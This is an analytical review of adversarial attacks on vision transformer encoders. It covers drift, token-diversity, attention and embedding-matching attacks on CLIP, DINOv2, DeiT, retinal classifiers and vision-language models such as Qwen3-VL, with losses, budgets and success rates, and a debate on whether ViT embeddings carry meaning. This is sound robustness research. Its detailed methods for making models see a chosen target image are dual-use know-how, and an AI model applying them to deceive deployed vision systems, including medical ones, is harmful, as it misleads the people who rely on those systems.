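The best choice of tokens to attack depends first on which ones the head uses. Image classifiers and search engines often use only the class token. Segmentation and depth heads need the patch tokens, and vision-language models such as LLaVA also use them. Some heads use the average of the patch tokens instead.

Attacks on one kind of token usually disturb the others as well. The class token gets all its information about a picture from the patch tokens. In the last block, it is updated using the patch tokens output by the previous block. An attack that changes all 196 patch tokens at the final output will normally have changed many of them by then, which disturbs the class token too. But an attack on the class token alone can succeed by changing the few patches that it attends to most. This may be why attacking the patch tokens damaged classification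 on PascalVOC more than attacking the class token did.

Patch tokens can change a lot while their average stays the same. Suppose an image has two patch tokens, (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose average is (2, 2). If an attack swaps them, each token's cosine similarity with its clean value falls to 0.6, but the average doesn't change. A segmentation head would give each patch the other's label, while a classifier that uses only the average would produce the same output as before. An attack that instead adds the same vector to both tokens moves the average but leaves the difference between the patches unchanged.

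### The two output tokens of a distilled DeiT

The distilled DeiT adds the probabilities from two heads, one reading the class token and the other the distillation token. Suppose an attack moves only the class token, so its head gives class A a probability of 0.1 and class B 0.9, while the distillation head still gives A 0.95 and B 0.05. The totals are 1.05 and 0.95, so the label remains A. Writing p_c and p_d for the probabilities from the class and distillation heads, B overtakes A only if

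p_c(B) − p_c(A) > p_d(A) − p_d(B)

A label attack on the class head pushes the score for B well above the score for A, the original label. A drift attack doesn't aim for this and may leave the two scores close, for example at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The label then stays at A if the distillation head scores A just over 0.2 higher than B.

However, it may be hard to move just one of the tokens. Both collect information from the same patch tokens, using the same keys and values, and differ only in their queries. A perturbation that changes patches both tokens attend to will move both. Their cosine similarity of 0.93 after the last layer doesn't show how closely they would move together, because it compares their positions for clean images. For a small perturbation δ, the class token moves by about J_c δ and the distillation token by about J_d δ, where J_c and J_d are their Jacobians, which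 can be very different even if the tokens have nearly the same value.

A direct test would attack either the class token or the distillation token and report how far both move. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked a distilled DeiT-B, but their loss covers all the tokens in a layer at once, so their results don't separate the effects of attacking each token. An attacker who doesn't know which tokens the head reads can minimise the sum of the two tokens' cosine similarities to their clean values. The distillation token doesn't protect a system whose head reads only the class token.

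### One layer at a time

Pulfer and colleagues ran their drift attack on each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S in turn, at 40 dB, and tested the results on PascalVOC with heads that read the last layer. The table shows most of the layers. Accuracy and mIoU are in per cent, and the cosine is always that of the class token after the last layer, whichever layer the attack used:

| Layer | Class token attack: accuracy | mIoU | Cosine | Patch token attack: accuracy | mIoU | Cosine |
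|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 0.7 | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 0.6 | 60.7 | 42.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
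| 12 | 7.5 | 19.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 11.5 | −0.3 |

Attacking the last layer works best on three of the four scores. The exception is the class token attack on classification, where attacking layer 11 works better by only 1.3 points, which may not mean much.

The weak results for layers 5 and 6 are more surprising. An attack on layer 3 does far more harm than one on layer 5, even though its effect has to pass through two more blocks, so damage does not simply increase with depth. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain this. One possibility is that the middle layers are easy to move in directions that have little effect on later layers. The cosine similarities are consistent with this, since the final class token keeps a similarity of 0.7 to its original value after an attack on the class token at layer 5. Checking the explanation would require knowing how far layer 5 itself moved, which the table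 does not show.

An attack that moves the final class token further doesn't always reduce accuracy more. Attacking that token directly lowers its cosine similarity to −0.8 and leaves 7.5% accuracy, while attacking the last layer's patch tokens lowers the class token's similarity only to −0.3 but leaves 0.1% accuracy.

### Patch Representation Misalignment

A drift attack can also use every layer at once. *As Firm As Their Foundations* calls its version Patch Representation Misalignment. It minimises

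L = Σ_l Σ_p cos(f_l^p(x), f_l^p(x + δ))

where f_l^p is token p after layer l. The sum covers all 12 layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and all the tokens, including the class token. The attack starts from random noise within a bound of 8/255, takes 250 steps and randomly resizes the image as it goes.

The targets are other systems built on CLIP encoders, some of them with a different architecture. The tests below use open-vocabulary segmentation models, which label pixels with classes that a user names in text. The table gives mIoU on COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs with 171 classes, for two versions of a model called CAT-Seg and the average over seven models, calculated from the published scores:

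| What the attack changes in CLIP ViT-B/16 | CAT-Seg with ViT-B | CAT-Seg with ViT-L | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.2 | 50.4 | 53.0 |
| All layers, cosine of each token | 4.2 | 22.4 | 19.9 |
| All layers, one flattened cosine | 12.1 | 34.6 | 30.1 |
| All layers, distance | 27.3 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| All layers, class token only | 22.2 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| Layer 6 only | 10.2 | 30.8 | 26.1 |
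| Last layer only | 11.2 | 35.0 | 31.8 |

The flattened version joins the tokens into one vector before computing the cosine, which gives tokens with larger norms more weight. Suppose the clean tokens are (10, 0) and (1, 0). Turning the first token by 90 degrees lowers the flattened cosine to 0.01, while turning the second lowers it only to 0.99. The average of the two tokens' cosines is 0.5 in both cases. An attack on the flattened cosine can therefore succeed while leaving the tokens with small norms, and the parts of the picture they represent, almost unchanged.

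The distance row comes from an older method based on mean-squared error, adapted here to maximise the l2 distance between features. Like the flattened cosine, distance gives more weight to tokens with large values. Both cosine attacks did much better than the distance attack. When a convolutional CLIP encoder replaced the ViT, the two cosine attacks averaged almost the same, at 11.2 and 12.3, so the benefit of treating tokens separately seems to depend on the architecture.

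The attack was weaker when it used a supervised ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet. The seven models kept an average mIoU of 36.8, compared with 19.9 when the attack used CLIP, and the advantage over the distance attack shrank from 22.4 points to 7.6. *As Firm As Their Foundations* suggests that training on image-text pairs makes the direction of CLIP's features more meaningful. But all the targets use CLIP encoders, so the attack could also be weaker because it transfers poorly from a different kind of encoder.

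Attacking all the layers clearly works best, which makes sense because some of the targets use features from inside the encoder instead of its final output. The comparison between layer 6 and the last layer is less reliable. Six of the seven scores in the last-layer row are identical to those in another table's row for an all-layer attack without random resizing, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

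The attack also reduced performance on other tasks. Under its strongest version, object detectors kept 29% of their clean performance on classes they had learned in training and 14% on new classes, where detection depends more on what CLIP has learned. Question answering was affected least, keeping about 67% of its clean performance.

### Making the tokens alike

Gao and colleagues' feature diversity perturbation instead makes an image's tokens more similar to each other in the hidden layers. It builds on feature collapse, the tendency of tokens in deep transformers to become increasingly similar. Attention gives each token a weighted average of all the values, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. Residual connections counteract this effect.

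To measure diversity, Gao and colleagues arrange the n tokens of a layer as the rows of a matrix z and subtract the average token z₀ from every row:

r(z) = ‖z − 1z₀ᵀ‖

Here 1 is a column of n ones, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The attack then maximises

J = −Σ_k [log r(z_k)]^β

over the chosen layers k, where β is an exponent that sets the strength of the effect. The tokens (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a diversity of 2. If both become (2, 2), the diversity is 0, although each token still has a cosine of 0.89 with its clean value. Swapping the two tokens would lower the cosines to 0.6 without changing the diversity. The method needs no labels, but it isn't a drift attack in the usual sense because it never compares the perturbed image with the clean one. For the same reason, it can start at the clean image without getting stuck.

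In their mathematical account of collapse, they wrongly state that the singular values of an attention matrix, which show how much it stretches or shrinks each component, cannot exceed 1. For example, if two tokens both attend only to the first, the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and its largest singular value is √2. The averaging argument doesn't depend on this claim.

For most models, Gao and colleagues attack the layer-normalised input to the MLP in layers 5 to 9. To choose these layers, they measured how similarly the layers of a distilled DeiT-B represent 50 images, and found three groups. They judged that the early group held too little information for classification and that the late group was too specific to one model to transfer well.

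The attack takes 30 steps with a bound of 16/255. It changes nearly every label on the model it was computed on, though slightly fewer than label attacks do. The main test is whether the perturbations transfer to other models. Perturbations computed on a supervised ViT-L/16 changed 56.5% of labels on DeiT-B, against 48.4% for a label attack with momentum. Those computed on the distilled DeiT-B changed 68.0% on the ordinary DeiT-B but only 20.2% on ViT-L, against 65.0% and 17.6% for the same label attack. A stronger label attack, which ignores the attention weights when it computes gradients, reached 67.5% on DeiT-B, only half a point below the new loss. Adding momentum to the diversity attack raised its score to 77.2%.

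Its effect on other tasks is more striking. Gao and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary DeiT-B and gave them to models for four other tasks:

| Target model | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, object detection | Mean average precision | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| SegFormer, segmentation | mIoU | 78.6 | 29.6 |
| ViTPose, body pose | Average precision | 75.5 | 43.7 |
| Swin-v2, depth | Relative error | 0.089 | 0.120 |

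Perturbations from the much smaller DeiT-S did about the same damage, so a larger source model brought no clear benefit.

### A generator trained on hidden features

The attacks described so far optimise a new perturbation for every image. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, instead trained a generator, a network that outputs a perturbed version of an input image in a single forward pass. They trained it on ImageNet for one epoch to lower the cosine similarity between the hidden features of the clean and perturbed images, with the perturbation bounded at 10/255. They took the features from two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE, because DINO's features mostly describe overall shapes and MAE's describe local texture.

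One attack, which trains a generator, was tested with queries, keys, values and whole tokens as the target. Whole tokens transferred worst. Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE, although the differences were smaller for DINO. The loss also gives more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token. This weighting helped when the generator was trained on DINO or MAE alone but hurt when it was trained on a supervised ViT, whose attention maps are noisier.

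Attacks on deeper layers tended to transfer better, but transfer fell at the final layer, so Wu and colleagues used the layer before it. Like Gao and colleagues, they attribute the drop to the final layer being too closely adapted to its own training task.

The generator trained on both DINO and MAE changed an average of 79.5% of labels across 12 other models, including convolutional networks and transformers. The average was 65.1% with DINO alone and 66.4% with MAE alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised encoders limit this kind of attack, and a supervised ViT did give worse results with their loss. However, Cross Domain Attack, an older generator trained against one supervised ViT-B/16, averaged 75.6% in the same test, which is higher than the result with DINO or MAE alone. Much of the final advantage therefore comes from combining the two encoders.

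### Same-model damage and transfer

These results disagree less than they first seem to, because the attacks have different goals:

| Work | Attacked encoder | Tested on | Layers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | DINOv2 ViT-S | The same encoder | Last |
| *As Firm As Their Foundations* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Systems built on various CLIP encoders | All |
| Gao and colleagues | ViT, DeiT and related classifiers | Mostly other classifiers | 5 to 9 |
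| Wu and colleagues | DINO and MAE ViT-B/16 | Other classifiers | Next to last |

If the target uses the same encoder as the one attacked, changing the last layer has the most direct effect because the target's head reads that layer. If it uses a different encoder, the attacker needs a disturbance that affects both, and features specific to the attacked encoder's training task don't help much in finding one. The CLIP results fit this explanation. On CAT-Seg with ViT-B, which has the same type of encoder as the one attacked, attacking layer 6 is only one point better than attacking the last layer, compared with an average of 6.6 points on the other six models. But this comparison depends on the row that may be a copying error.

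The attack's goal doesn't fully explain which layer works best. Wu and colleagues found that transfer kept improving as they attacked deeper layers, up to the next-to-last. For the convolutional CLIP encoder, an attack on the last layer transferred much better than one on a middle layer. The loss also matters, because one that reduces token diversity has little effect in layers where the tokens are already alike, while a cosine loss doesn't have this limit.

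Gao and colleagues fooled the attacked model almost every time by targeting its middle layers, while Pulfer and colleagues got weak results from the same layers. Gao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, a much larger budget than the 40 dB used by Pulfer and colleagues. Attacks on the middle layers may therefore be weak only at small budgets, or only on DINOv2. Repeating the layer-by-layer experiment at both budgets, on DINOv2 and a second encoder, would distinguish between these explanations.

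### Attacks on attention

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* targets the attention weights of the last layer. Its loss multiplies the clean image's attention weight between each pair of patch tokens by the corresponding weight for the perturbed image, then sums the products. Minimising this sum moves attention away from the patches that originally received most of it.

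Suppose a patch token's attention weights are 0.1 on the class token and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three patches. Its loss at the clean image is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.41. If the attack swaps the patch weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. If it moves all the weight to the class token, the loss is 0, because the sum excludes that token. The attack can therefore minimise the loss without shifting attention to the wrong part of the image. Unlike a drift loss, this loss generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

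The paper compares this attack with one on the embedding and with a combination of the two. (The printed embedding loss has the wrong sign for an attack that minimises it, as it would keep the embedding close to the original.) The bound was 2/255 for classification and retrieval and 8/255 for the other tasks:

| Task and measure | Encoder | Clean | Embedding | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
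| Classification, attack success | ViT-B/16 | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| Retrieval, correct caption not in top ten | CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | 97.4% | 74.8% | 97.7% |
| Captions, CIDEr | CLIP ViT-L | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 45.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Depth, root-mean-square error | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

Attacking the embedding works better than attacking attention for classification and for retrieval on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. Attacking attention works better for captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. According to the paper, this is because classification and retrieval depend on a summary of the whole image, while the other tasks depend on relations between its parts.

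The tasks also differ in their encoders and budgets, so the table can't show that the task alone decides which attack is better. The attention attack's advantage on depth is particularly doubtful. On the smaller DINOv2 ViT-S, the depth error was 1.50 for the attention attack and 1.44 for the embedding attack. With the same bound, the plain drift attack of Kowalczuk and colleagues did slightly more damage than the attention attack on ViT-S and slightly less on ViT-B. A well-optimised embedding attack can therefore damage depth estimates about as much as an attack on attention. If the embedding loss used only the class token, the gap for segmentation could come from leaving out the patch tokens.

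In preliminary tests, attacking attention worked best at the last layer and slightly less well at earlier layers. This agrees with Pulfer and colleagues' results for attacks on the same encoder. Perturbations from CLIP's ViT-B/16 transferred poorly to a convolutional CLIP, making it miss the top caption for only 6.1% of images with the attention attack and 6.6% with the embedding attack.

### Where these attacks rank in 2026

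Papers on transfer often compare a new attack with weak or outdated alternatives. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred attacks in a common framework, most with a bound of 16/255. It tested each untargeted attack on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences. The overall score is the average share of images that these 13 targets misclassify, and the targets can include the model used to compute the attack.

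Feature diversity perturbation scored 48.4%, ninth of ten attacks designed for vision transformers. The best, LL2S, scored 75.6%. A version of the label attack that ignores attention gradients scored 53.6%, although Gao and colleagues had found feature diversity perturbation slightly better than such an attack in most cases. The number of steps may explain part of the reversal. Gao and colleagues say that their loss needs more and larger steps than usual and used 30 steps of 3/255, whereas the benchmark's standard setting for untargeted attacks is ten steps of 1.6/255.

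The generator of Wu and colleagues came third of seven, with 58.5%. LTP, which also maximises the distance between clean and perturbed features, came first with 75.1%, and Cross Domain Attack came second with 69.6%. The generator had the highest score of the seven on the benchmark's plain ViT, at 56.3%. But on Swin, another transformer, it scored 53.1% against LTP's 94.1%, so training on ViT features doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer well to every kind of transformer.

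All of these score well below OPS, which reached 91.2% with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. OPS averages gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image and the model. Improving how gradients are computed seems to help transfer more than choosing a better layer, just as the choice of optimiser mattered more in the iBOT experiment than the choice between drift and a wrong label. The benchmark's untargeted tables don't include Patch Representation Misalignment or the attention attack. They also count only wrong labels, so an attack that ranks low in them could still seriously damage segmentation or captions.

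## Matching another image's embedding, and what it shows about meaning

A drift attack only has to move an embedding far from where it started, and the result may resemble the embedding of no real picture. A matching attack needs a destination. The attacker chooses a source image x and a target image x_t, then changes the source until its embedding is as close as possible to the target's:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

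The attacker still needs no label and no head. If the perturbed source's embedding matches the target's exactly, every head produces the same output for both images, because its only input is the embedding. The attacker can therefore choose the output by choosing the target, which a drift attack does not allow.

A matching attack can start from the clean image, where the gradient is normally nonzero because the two clean embeddings differ. The gradient of half the squared distance between the embeddings with respect to the pixels is Jᵀ(f(x) − f(x_t)), where J is the encoder's Jacobian.

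Matching usually requires a larger perturbation than causing the same amount of drift. In the earlier example, the clean embedding is (1, 0, 0), and one pixel direction moves the second number with a sensitivity of 3 while another moves the third with a sensitivity of 0.5. To reach a target at (1, 0.3, 0.3), the attacker has to move 0.1 in the first direction and 0.6 in the second, a total l2 length of 0.61. The cosine with the clean embedding falls only to 0.92. An attacker who wanted only drift would put the same budget entirely into the sensitive direction and reach (1, 1.82, 0), where the cosine is 0.48. That attacker can ignore directions in which the encoder is insensitive, but an attacker who wants a match has to close the gap between the two embeddings in those directions too.

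A close match always causes drift, though. If the attack reduces the distance between the source and target embeddings to a fraction r of its original value, then by the triangle inequality the source's embedding has moved by at least 1 − r of the original distance.

### Guide images on convolutional networks

Sabour, Cao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016). They call the target a guide image and usually let each colour value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They optimised the image with L-BFGS-B, which estimates curvature as well as slope and can keep every pixel within fixed limits. They mainly attacked layer FC7 of Caffenet, a convolutional network. This layer outputs 4,096 numbers, which feed the layer that computes the class scores. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes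 the target as an image of a different class, but the attack's objective contains no label.

For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, Caffenet never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label. Several other convolutional networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

Sabour and colleagues also measured how much of the distance between source and guide remained after the attack. They did this on the trained Caffenet and on copies whose weights they had set at random and never trained. In one of these copies they made the random weights orthogonal, meaning perpendicular to one another. The average shares were:

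| Largest change to a colour value | Trained, early layer (Conv2) | Trained, FC7 | Orthogonal random weights, FC7 | Ordinary random weights, FC7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15/255 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Late layers are much easier to match than early ones. At 10/255, the FC7 vector moves about seven-eighths of the way to the guide's, while the early layer's vector moves a third of the way.

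The matched embeddings also resembled those of natural images. On Caffenet, 71% of the perturbed images had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7 as their guide, and on GoogLeNet 87% did. When Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the natural images around each guide, the perturbed images fitted it about as well as nearby natural images did, while images from a label attack fitted it less well. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings might therefore catch a label attack but miss a matching attack.

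One experiment replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image to test whether near-linear behaviour could explain the result. The resulting perturbations left at least 80% of the distance to the guide, so the attack depends on recomputing the gradient as the image changes. Low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Other networks mislabelled an average of 54% of the perturbed images, but usually not with the guide's label, so the disturbance transferred better than the match to the guide.

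### CLIP, DeiT and other transformers

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied the attack to vision transformers. Their main encoder was the ViT-H of ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. The encoder comes from OpenCLIP, has 630 million parameters and produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They used the same squared distance as Sabour and colleagues but set no perturbation bound. They ran gradient descent from the source image and found that the pixels had changed very little by the time the embeddings matched. Matching took about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 at 0.09, whereas a typical drift attack takes 50.

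The paper has measurements for only some of its claims. It gives the step counts, curves of the loss, cosine and average pixel change for a typical pair, and estimates of how sensitive the encoder is around particular images, which the next section covers with the layer measurements. For everything else, it shows example pictures for three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and for BEiT, DeiT, Swin, MAE and MSN. Each example shows a source, a target, the perturbed source and a low-dimensional projection of their embeddings. Salman and colleagues write that they chose the examples at random and that the method worked on every image they tried, but they give no success rate, number of pairs or image-quality score for any model.

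For DeiT, the paper shows that matches exist, but not how often an attacker can find one or how large a bound that requires. The projections add little evidence, because two embeddings can agree in a few directions and differ in hundreds of others. The classification results are better evidence, because ImageBind's unmodified zero-shot classifier put each perturbed source in the class of its target.

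### Retinal photographs

In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) added a bound and measured success rates. Their method, Projected Representation Matching, is PGD on the squared distance between embeddings, with steps along the gradient instead of its sign. For each test image, they chose a target with a different true label.

The main encoder was MIL-VT, a vision transformer for photographs of the retina, which they fine-tuned with labels. It has two embeddings, one from the class token and one that pools the patch tokens. APTOS2019 grades diabetic eye disease in five steps, and RFMiD2020 separates normal from diseased eyes. They also attacked MedViT, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, on small images of blood cells and skin. The table gives percentages, averaged over two bounds for MIL-VT:

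| Images | Attacked embedding | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after matching | Given the target's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, class token | 81.3 | 5.78 | 75.9 |
| APTOS2019 | MIL-VT, pooled patches | 81.3 | 5.03 | 74.1 |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, class token | 87.2 | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| RFMiD2020 | MIL-VT, pooled patches | 87.2 | 27.0 | 73.0 |
| bloodMNIST | MedViT | 91.1 | 17.8 | 85.5 |
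| dermaMNIST | MedViT | 74.3 | 51.5 | 73.5 |

The 5.78% is the mean of 6.03% at ε = 0.02 and 5.53% at ε = 0.10. Raising the bound fivefold made almost no difference, so most of the matches probably needed no more than 0.02, or about 5/255 if the colour scale runs from 0 to 1.

These accuracies can fall below chance because every target has a different label from its source. With a perfect classifier and perfect matches, accuracy would be zero and every image would get its target's label. On RFMiD2020, which has only two labels, the last two columns must add up to 100, so the last column adds no information.

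The MedViT rows add up to more than 100, which the stated method doesn't allow, because an image cannot get both its own label and a different label. The simplest explanation is that some of these pairs had the same label, in which case the fall in accuracy understates the effect. The two columns could also come from different sets of images.

Incomplete matching seems to be part of the reason some images didn't get the target's label, judging by the measurements Shams and colleagues report. They write that they could match the embeddings closely in every case and that classifier errors are the main reason. If the embeddings matched perfectly, the images would get the target's true label about as often as the classifier is right on clean images, which is 87% of the time on RFMiD2020. The attack's rate was 73% to 74%, and the average cosine between perturbed and target embeddings was only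 0.77. The gap was smaller on APTOS2019, where the average cosine was 0.84.

### Matching the tokens of a vision-language model

Most earlier matching attacks on vision-language models needed bounds of 8/255 or 16/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar showed in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026) that 4/255 can be enough when the attacker has the whole model. They matched every visual token that the language model receives to the target image's token at the same position, instead of matching a single embedding.

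An attack counted as a complete success only if the model named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source's object was present. On Qwen3-VL, with a bound of 4/255, this happened for 38% of 469 image pairs, while the model confirmed the target's object for about 81%. Many of its descriptions mixed the two pictures, for example by placing the target's cat on the source's sunlit stone steps. For video, a bound of 1/255 was enough for complete success in 36% of pairs.

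The experiments also show that removing one image's content from the tokens doesn't put another's in its place. Zhang and colleagues adapted the older PA-Attack to aim for a target without matching tokens position by position. At 16/255, the model's answers denied the source's object in 31% of images but named the target's in only about 0.5%.

The attack reached similar success rates on Qwen2.5-VL but did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps. One AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and no human checked its judgements, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general result.

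### From matching to meaning

Shams and colleagues conclude that the representations of vision transformers are not semantically meaningful, and Salman and colleagues that the meaning in them is fundamentally limited. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, from the same university group, start from the same observations. The argument runs as follows:

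1. The source and its perturbed copy look the same to people.
2. A representation that captures meaning places images that look the same close together.
3. These encoders place the source and its copy far apart.

Therefore, their representations do not capture meaning.

Shams and colleagues divide meaningfulness into stability, which requires similar medical conditions to have similar representations, and distinctiveness, which requires different conditions to have distinguishable ones. The numbered argument concerns stability. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had already made the corresponding argument about distinctiveness for convolutional networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They reason that if a representation described an image's high-level content, two images could share a representation only if they shared that content. A successful matching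 attack violates both conditions, because the altered copy's representation is no longer close to that of its source image and is nearly the same as that of its target.

A ViT-B/16 reduces 150,528 colour values to 768 numbers, so a great many images must end up with nearly the same embedding. A good encoder would do this with two photographs of the same dog, but these encoders are criticised for also doing it with images of a healthy eye and a diseased one.

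### Whether the two images look the same

Good evidence supports the claim that people see no difference in everyday photographs. Sabour and colleagues report finding no natural image in which the guide image was visible in the result, and a bound of 4/255 limits the change to each pixel value to 1.6% of the range from black to white.

For the medical images, Shams and colleagues measured PSNR and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images:

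| Images | PSNR, source and copy | SSIM, source and copy | PSNR, target and copy | SSIM, target and copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | 42.6 dB | 0.972 | 28.7 dB | 0.764 |
| RFMiD2020 | 43.5 dB | 0.982 | 27.5 dB | 0.742 |
| bloodMNIST | 55.5 dB | 0.997 | 12.7 dB | 0.401 |
| dermaMNIST | 53.1 dB | 0.995 | 14.5 dB | 0.553 |

The copies are much closer to their sources than to their targets. But a high PSNR doesn't guarantee that a doctor would see the same disease in a copy and its source, because PSNR averages over the whole image and a diagnosis can depend on a tiny spot. In an image of 384 by 384 pixels, changing only a square of 6 by 6 pixels, by half the range from black to white, gives a PSNR of 42.1 dB, which is about the average for APTOS2019. The changed square would still be easy to see.

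The perturbation bound is better protection here. At ε = 0.02 no pixel can change enough to create such a spot, whereas at 0.10 a faint one is possible. The attack worked equally well at 0.02, so the claim probably holds, but Shams and colleagues did not ask clinicians to grade the copies.

The matches for blood cells and skin, which have very high PSNR scores, may exist only for images with fractional colour values. A PSNR of 55.5 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.4 of one level in an ordinary image file, so rounding to whole levels could erase much of the perturbation. Shams and colleagues don't describe rounding their images. Zhang and colleagues did evaluate their attack on images with whole levels.

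Attacks built to transfer between models tend to be more visible. Mei and colleagues compared their own drift attack with two matching attacks of this kind, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack. In one example, both left recognisable outlines of fruit from the target image on a picture of a green leaf. Pairs like these can't support the argument about meaning, because the embedding may reflect something that people can also see.

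### Average and worst-case closeness

The second premise could mean that images which look the same usually have close embeddings, or that they always do. Matching attacks refute only the stronger version, because an optimiser searches for the exceptions.

The gap between a typical change and the worst one is large for any encoder that compresses images this much. Let s be the largest singular value of the Jacobian, so that a small perturbation of l2 length ε can move the embedding by at most εs. For a perturbation in a random direction, the root-mean-square movement is

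ε · √(sum of the squared singular values / number of colour values)

A ViT-B/16 has at most 768 nonzero singular values, none larger than s, and 150,528 colour values, so the movement is at most εs · √(768/150,528) = εs/14. The movement is largest when all the singular values are equal. If a few dominate, random changes move the embedding even less. An encoder can therefore be stable under almost every small change but very unstable in a few directions.

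Embeddings group ordinary pictures by content, as the accuracy of DINO's nearest-neighbour classifier showed. It seems odd to call such a representation meaningless, so a defender of the argument has to explain why a representation must group images by content even in the worst case to capture meaning.

The evidence is mixed on whether biological vision meets the stronger requirement. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that carries information about objects. They fitted a model to the recordings, used the model to compute perturbations to pictures, showed the monkey the perturbed pictures and refitted the model over six days.

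Every recorded site was sensitive to small changes. Perturbations with an average l2 length of 4.0 made pictures from a site's least preferred category produce as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories.

However, Guo and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each site, so the results don't show that a single perturbation can move the whole population's response. The monkey also only had to look at the pictures, not identify them, and its recognition may well have been stable even though the individual sites were not. Still, the recordings show that a neural response can help carry meaning and yet be unstable under the small change that affects it most.

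### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Another objection is that the source and its copy may differ in something real. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the class but go unnoticed by people. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if its average product with the label, E[y · f(x)], is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

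To show that such features exist, they perturbed training images with a label attack until a standard classifier assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then gave the images that class as their label. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new set look like mistakes. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
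|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs cats. The new networks still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would get 10%, so they must have learned from the invisible perturbations.

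Ilyas and colleagues also used matching directly. They altered one image so that its features matched those of a second, then gave it the second image's label. When they used a standard network for the matching, the altered images still looked more like the first image. However, a new network trained on them classified ordinary images well, even when its architecture differed from that of the matching network.

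A matched copy of a cat picture may contain a pattern that is associated with dogs in ordinary photographs. If so, an encoder that embeds the copy closer to dog pictures is using real evidence about the class, though no person would accept that evidence. On this view, the second premise of the argument about meaning is wrong because it treats human perception as the only measure of how similar two images are.

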